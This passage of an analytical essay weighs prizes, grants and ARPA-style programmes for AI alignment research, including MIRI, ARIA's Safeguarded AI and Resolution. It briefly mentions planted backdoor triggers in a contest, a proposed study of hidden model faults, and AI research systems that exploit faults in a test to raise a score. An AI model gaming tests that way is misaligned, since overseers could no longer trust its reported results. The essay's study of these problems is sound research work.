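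The Inverse Scaling Prize gave newcomers publication credit, a more lasting benefit than $5,000. Seventeen people who wrote winning tasks, one of them anonymous, became coauthors of the organisers' paper. Coauthorship could help a student get a research job, but it doesn't show that anyone stayed in the field.

The choice of judges also affects who enters a contest. One critic of the AI Alignment Awards complained that established scientists wouldn't take the contest seriously without a senior machine-learning researcher on the judging panel. The organisers replied that they hadn't designed it for established scientists.

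There is better evidence that the contests spread problem statements. The ELK prize drew nearly 200 proposals in about two months. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explained the problem to general readers. In the AI Alignment Awards, one winner compared his method to the centre's research, and a judge thought another winning idea would probably need ways of eliciting a model's latent beliefs. But the centre had published its report only shortly before announcing the prize, and the report might have spread almost as far without the prize.

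None of the contests had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many entrants would have done the same work without a prize, or whether $680,000 in small grants would have achieved more. To learn whether a contest recruits people, an organiser could invite a random half of a list of suitable students and compare how many in each half were working on alignment three years later. If the figures were 2 per cent of the uninvited and 4 per cent of the invited, the trial would need about 1,100 students in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

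Contests are better at solving problems when the organisers already know the answer. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes one in which the organisers planted four triggers in an image-recognition model and asked people to find them. Two of the five successful entries identified all four, for a share of $1,000 per trigger. The discovery of a planted trigger is much easier to verify than that of a fault nobody planted, so the contest tests tools for finding unplanted faults but doesn't solve that harder problem.

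More recent contests have also favoured results that organisers can check by running them. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, offered bounties for scenarios in which AI models misbehave. The ARC Prize, which drew 1,455 teams in 2025, added milestone prizes in 2026 for the best open-source solutions partway through the contest.

Proposals like those for ELK are arguments, so organisers can't filter AI-written entries by running them. They could instead build on the contest's rule that every entry had to answer the counterexamples the judges had already published. A model could now try all the published counterexamples on each new proposal before a person reads it. This would remove most repeated ideas with little effort. It would also give entrants a reason to have another model write persuasive replies to the counterexamples, and the judges would still have to work out which replies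 were true.

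## Large grants and ARPA-style programmes for AI safety

The five contests together paid out about $680,000. In 2017, a funder gave one AI safety group more than five times as much in a single grant, while still doubting the value of the group's research. Funders have since given much larger sums, but they have had the same difficulty as the contests' judges, because nobody knows exactly what good work on the problem looks like.

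### A grant despite poor reviews

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions. One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to give a sensible probability to a mathematical statement that would take too long to check, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is 7. Another was how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

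Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to evaluate. In 2016 it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Two of the funder's technical advisers reviewed each of the first four, and the funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth confidential, so only one adviser and Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

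Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on reflective reasoning, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement looks right so far, since today's leading AI systems all use deep learning.

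MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews contained little information. Suppose the funder thought the research had a 30 per cent chance of being good, and that reviewers would be unimpressed by good research 80 per cent of the time and by bad research 90 per cent of the time. One unimpressed reviewer should then lower the funder's estimate only to 28 per cent. But any group could use this argument to dismiss any negative review. To its credit, MIRI (2016) didn't, and called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable.

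Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It decided on $500,000, partly because it might be wrong about MIRI's research and few other funders were likely to support it. It also wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field. The grant was partly a recognition prize for MIRI's in-depth writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested, and partly compensation for the time its staff had spent on the review.

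The funder meant the size of the grant to signal how much it valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, the funder also recommended $5.56 million that year to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the amount it had refused to give the year before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that MIRI had kept confidential in 2016. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone like that who was so excited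 about MIRI's work. The views of Open Philanthropy's other advisers, on balance, still left it sceptical.

The review worked much like a golden ticket, since one strong supporter outweighed a lukewarm group. This is defensible if the funder only wanted to know whether the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. But a funder that asks enough people will usually find someone who loves the work, even if it leads nowhere. If each of eight independent reviewers has a one in ten chance of loving such work, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will. This reviewer's reputation makes the praise more informative than praise from one of those hypothetical reviewers, but it is still one person's opinion.

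The new grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever it liked. The reviewers had assessed its Agent Foundations research, but in 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to finding new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. It kept most of the new work private, so outsiders had little chance to assess it.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), director Nate Soares wrote that the new project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, nearly three times the annual amount it had considered too much in 2016.

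Manso's model supports tolerating failures like this, but it assumes the researcher learns from them. Soares's three explanations would each lead to a different next step, and because the work was private, other researchers couldn't examine it to decide between them. The grants may still have helped MIRI admit the failure. MIRI wasn't holding a fundraiser that winter because it already had enough money, so it had less reason to overstate its results.

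Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 MIRI's favourite public results included infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. By 2024 MIRI's leaders had lost much of their hope in technical research. Its chief executive announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority, because the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June to work independently (MIRI, 2024).

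It would be unfair to judge the grants only by whether MIRI solved alignment, because Open Philanthropy had also hoped they would bring more people and ideas into the field. Progress on that second goal is much easier to check. Open Philanthropy could find out what everyone who worked at MIRI on these grants did next, and ask researchers elsewhere which of MIRI's ideas they had used.

### The plan for Safeguarded AI

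Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave one person much more control. David Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof that its actions were safe enough. For an electricity grid, it might work like this:

1. Engineers and AI systems together write a mathematical model of the grid, and the engineers check it.
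2. They write a safety requirement in the language of the model, such as a limit on the chance that the AI causes a blackout that wouldn't have happened without it.
3. One AI system learns to run the grid, while another looks for a proof that it meets the requirement.
4. A simple program that people have good reason to trust checks the proof.
5. If the proof fails, a more cautious backup system runs the grid.

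Ordinary safety tests can cover only some of the situations an AI system may encounter, while a proof can cover every situation in the model. But the proof can't show that the model describes the real grid or that the requirement includes everything people care about. Dalrymple planned to choose applications that scientists already understood well, where the main difficulty was the number of components. That choice was sensible for a demonstration, but it excluded problems like honesty, for which nobody can yet write the requirement in step 2.

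He also had a political aim. He guessed that people expected AI with such guarantees to take 30 years to develop and to capture only 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. If a successful programme changed these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, he argued, rival developers might find it rational to agree to use powerful AI only in this way.

The programme had three parts, each intended to answer an objection to the plan.

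| Part of the programme | Objection | Planned demonstration | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Nobody can state formally what it means to be safe in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and safety requirements | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | Training an AI system to meet such a requirement would cost too much | A simulated controller that is provably safe and also performs better than ordinary ones | ARIA cancelled the main award |
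| Applications | Nobody would use the result | An organisation that keeps such a system in everyday use | ARIA shifted the focus to cybersecurity |

### Stopping the machine-learning award

In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to write 30 to 50 pages, find at least £3.6 million from other funders, and propose a measure of progress for each of four objectives. They also had to predict how these measures would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI.

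ARIA cancelled the award because of those general improvements. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because he now thought many of the abilities they were supposed to develop would soon appear anyway. One colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed when they called him.

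ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools, as Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. She had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also cancelled a planned call for applications to physical systems such as power grids. It decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it thought reliable tools were most urgently needed.

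Advocates of ARPA-style programmes want directors to have this freedom. Dalrymple gave up a major part of a programme, not just one project, after a few conversations, although he says it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so late. ARIA had funded only a few teams to prepare proposals before offering the full £18 million, so it could change course cheaply.

The decision to cancel seems right if Dalrymple's forecast was right. If there was a 70 per cent chance that AI companies would develop the same abilities in time, the award could have made a difference only in the other 30 per cent of cases, so ARIA would in effect have been paying £60 million for each case in which its money was needed. But the forecast may be wrong, and the award was also meant to create a secure non-profit organisation with a board whose only mission was to serve the public, which better commercial models don't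 provide.

Some of the programme's other assumptions also became less plausible. Ammann thinks an international agreement to use gatekeepers is now less likely to arrive in time. ARIA had hoped that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false. Progress in AI may have made the original methods easier to develop, but these two changes weakened the reason for using them. Dalrymple wanted to show governments and companies a way to develop very powerful AI safely. Under the new plan, the programme mainly helps society protect itself while governments and companies develop AI in other ways.

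The director of Safeguarded AI could replace a method quickly when the reasons for it changed. But he couldn't keep the original goal achievable, because that depended on decisions by governments and AI companies.

The new goal is still worthwhile. DARPA had shown that formally verified software, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification, could withstand determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much work for large systems, and AI might greatly reduce that work. One of Dalrymple's examples is a verified firewall to protect power and water systems that now send their messages over the internet. But people still have to write the specification, and Ammann expects it to become the part that most needs careful checking.

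It may be harder to tell whether the revised programme has succeeded. Ammann wants credible demonstrations on important systems, and expects to keep updating what counts as ambitious as AI improves. This is reasonable when the technology changes so quickly, but it makes it easier to describe almost any result as a success. When the programme ends in 2027, ARIA could test its most important forecast separately by checking whether ordinary commercial models can do what the cancelled award was supposed to achieve. If they can't, Dalrymple stopped too early.

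### Sixty grants from one fund

Britain's AI Security Institute spread its money much more widely. It published a research agenda, invited applications from researchers in fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, and received more than 800. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, and roughly one application in thirteen succeeded.

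The agenda lists questions that might matter for alignment but lets mathematicians choose their own methods. The project also offers computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers, who can explain why an elegant result wouldn't apply to real AI systems. This help is probably especially valuable to newcomers, who are often good at the mathematics but don't know the problem well.

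The funders include several governments, charities and AI companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies might prefer research that makes their current methods look adequate. Having many funders makes it harder for one company to decide what the fund supports, and an expert board advises the project. But a joint fund gives a single group of reviewers a lot of influence over the field. If they share a mistaken idea of the problem, an applicant who disagrees has fewer other places to apply.

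The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who changed topics for this project therefore can't count on another round, and may return to their old ones, as the NIH's grant winners did. Some of the institute's alignment researchers have also left for a new organisation, so grant holders may lose advisers they were relying on.

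It is too early to judge the projects, but the institute has what it needs for a useful study. It could compare the 60 weakest winners with the 60 strongest rejected applicants by asking experts, in five years, to assess their work without knowing who was funded. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. It would probably miss a smaller benefit, but it could show how many rejected applicants kept working on alignment without the money.

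### A $160 million bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues left to start a non-profit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment research group. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Resolution $160 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round and 320 times MIRI's first grant.

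Resolution wants to move alignment research closer to "even footing" with the leading AI companies. It thinks the companies' safety research mostly reacts to problems after they appear, and that no one knows when their methods will stop working. It wants principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in training will also behave well elsewhere.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour very rare given enough training and data. For example, in AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. If a lie is harder to defend than the truth, honesty may be the best strategy. But proving this wouldn't show that real training leads the systems to that strategy. Resolution acknowledges this problem and expresses hope that research on how neural networks learn will help solve it.

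This is an example of why Resolution wants several kinds of theory in one organisation. One group's result may fill a gap in another's, and researchers who talk every day will notice this sooner than separate groups that exchange ideas twice a year. Research directors will be largely free to choose their own topics and staff, which should preserve some of the independence of smaller groups.

Resolution describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail. If it made five independent bets, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 41 per cent. But the bets all depend to some extent on AI systems doing much of the research. If this automation has an even chance of working, and each bet has a 20 per cent chance of success with it and none without it, the chance of at least one success falls to 34 per cent. The best argument for a single organisation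 is that cooperation might raise each bet's chances enough to make up for these shared risks.

### Proofs and scores

Resolution argues for theory partly because AI systems can now help with it. It claims that theory offers more sources of "ground truth" than experiments aimed only at raising a score, and even that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. An AI system doing research to raise a score can exploit a fault in the test and, as the multitask model predicts, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. A proof is harder to fake because each step has to follow from earlier ones.

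This is true of whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not of whether the theorem matters. A researcher who wants publishable proofs can choose definitions that make them easy, just as one who wants a high score can choose an easy test. Resolution agrees that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that its own theories will be simplified, so it plans to check theory and experiments against each other. This will help less if the theorists and experimenters share the same mistaken picture of how an AI system could deceive them.

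Resolution also warns that AI systems used to automate research make mistakes, and that mistakes in judging which questions are worth asking can be very hard to catch. It says automated research may not work in time, even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive anyone.

### Six weeks, and no stated test

Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. That is fast for such a large sum, especially compared with the effort that went into MIRI's $500,000 grant. But the funder had ten more years of experience by then, and Resolution's founders had long records in the field. Speed is also more valuable if, as Resolution believes, artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Even so, a quick decision leaves less time to find an expert who disagrees.

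Resolution's grant has a fixed $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Without the technical milestones of an ARPA-style programme, Resolution could earn the second part by growing, whether or not its research was going well. Evidence from other sciences also suggests that large grants tend to make people expand what they are already doing.

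Resolution may grow partly by drawing researchers from other groups. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to pay well above what universities and non-profit organisations usually pay. It admits that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage for others, and it doesn't plan to hire people who need much training. If it mostly hires people who already worked on alignment, much of the grant will pay for higher salaries and closer cooperation rather than for adding researchers to the field. The grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere, which could offset some of this.

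Resolution hasn't said what would count as failure. It aims either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is difficult. Both would be valuable, but an organisation that studies a hard problem will nearly always find some evidence that it is hard. A stricter test in the summer of 2028 could count the grant as a failure if all of these were true:

- No AI developer had changed how it trains or tests its leading models because of Resolution's work.
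- Independent experts hadn't accepted any of the obstacles it found as a serious barrier to a method that people had actually hoped to use.
- Other researchers weren't using its theorems or software in their own work.

The first condition fits Resolution's complaint that no theory group has yet affected how companies build their largest AI systems. None of the conditions is perfect. A company might adopt a bad method because it is cheap, and a good theorem might take ten years to be useful. But a funder that expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long for results without contradicting itself.

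Coefficient Giving could also ask outsiders to recheck a random sample of the results that AI systems produced. If a tenth of them were wrong, and a later result relied on seven independent ones, the chance that all seven were correct would be less than even.

### Tractable questions and hard ones

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a judge of the AI Alignment Awards, argued in a 2024 essay that alignment research selects for tractable questions over hard ones. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light, the image that LeCun had used against critics who wanted more theory. Wentworth would probably agree with Resolution that the field has made too few kinds of bets.

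Funding decisions can shift a field away from a hard problem even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. Suppose 20 of 100 new researchers choose the hard problem and 80 choose something tractable. After two years, 10 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second have results. If funders renew only people with results, two researchers remain on the hard problem and 56 on tractable ones. The share working on the hard problem has fallen from 20 to about 3 per cent, even though nobody changed their mind. The remaining researchers then train the next group and review its proposals, which makes the imbalance worse.

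The usual reply is that experiments give researchers feedback they badly need. People who think about a hard problem without testing their ideas can be wrong for years, and tractable questions sometimes lead to the hard ones. Both sides can cite MIRI. Its leaders chose questions they thought were fundamental, when few others would, and three years later they couldn't tell why their main project had failed. Wentworth's supporters could fairly answer that one failure is to be expected on a difficult problem, and that the field needs more such attempts. But more attempts will help only if somebody can learn from the ones that fail.

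In a study from August 2026, automated AI researchers mitigated ten specified alignment failures. This supports the people who favour experiments, because a specified failure gives a researcher something to test against, and that feedback is apparently good enough for AI systems to make progress on their own. It also suggests that Dalrymple was right to expect AI to take over some research that funders would otherwise have paid people to do.

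But Wentworth is worried about failures that nobody has managed to describe, and somebody had already specified these ten. If AI systems can fix specified failures cheaply, paying people to fix them becomes less useful, and paying people to find and describe new ones becomes more useful. Automation could also make the imbalance worse by producing so many results on tractable questions that work on the hard ones looks even less productive.

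A harder version of the study would hide the failures from the researchers. One team could train 20 AI models, give half of them a fault that appears only in unusual situations, and tell nobody else which models were faulty. Automated researchers would have to find the faults before they could fix them. If they did almost as well as they had with specified failures, Wentworth's distinction would matter less than he thinks. If they fixed only the faults that people had pointed out, funders would have a good reason to pay people to search for problems, even though most of those people would have found nothing by their first review.
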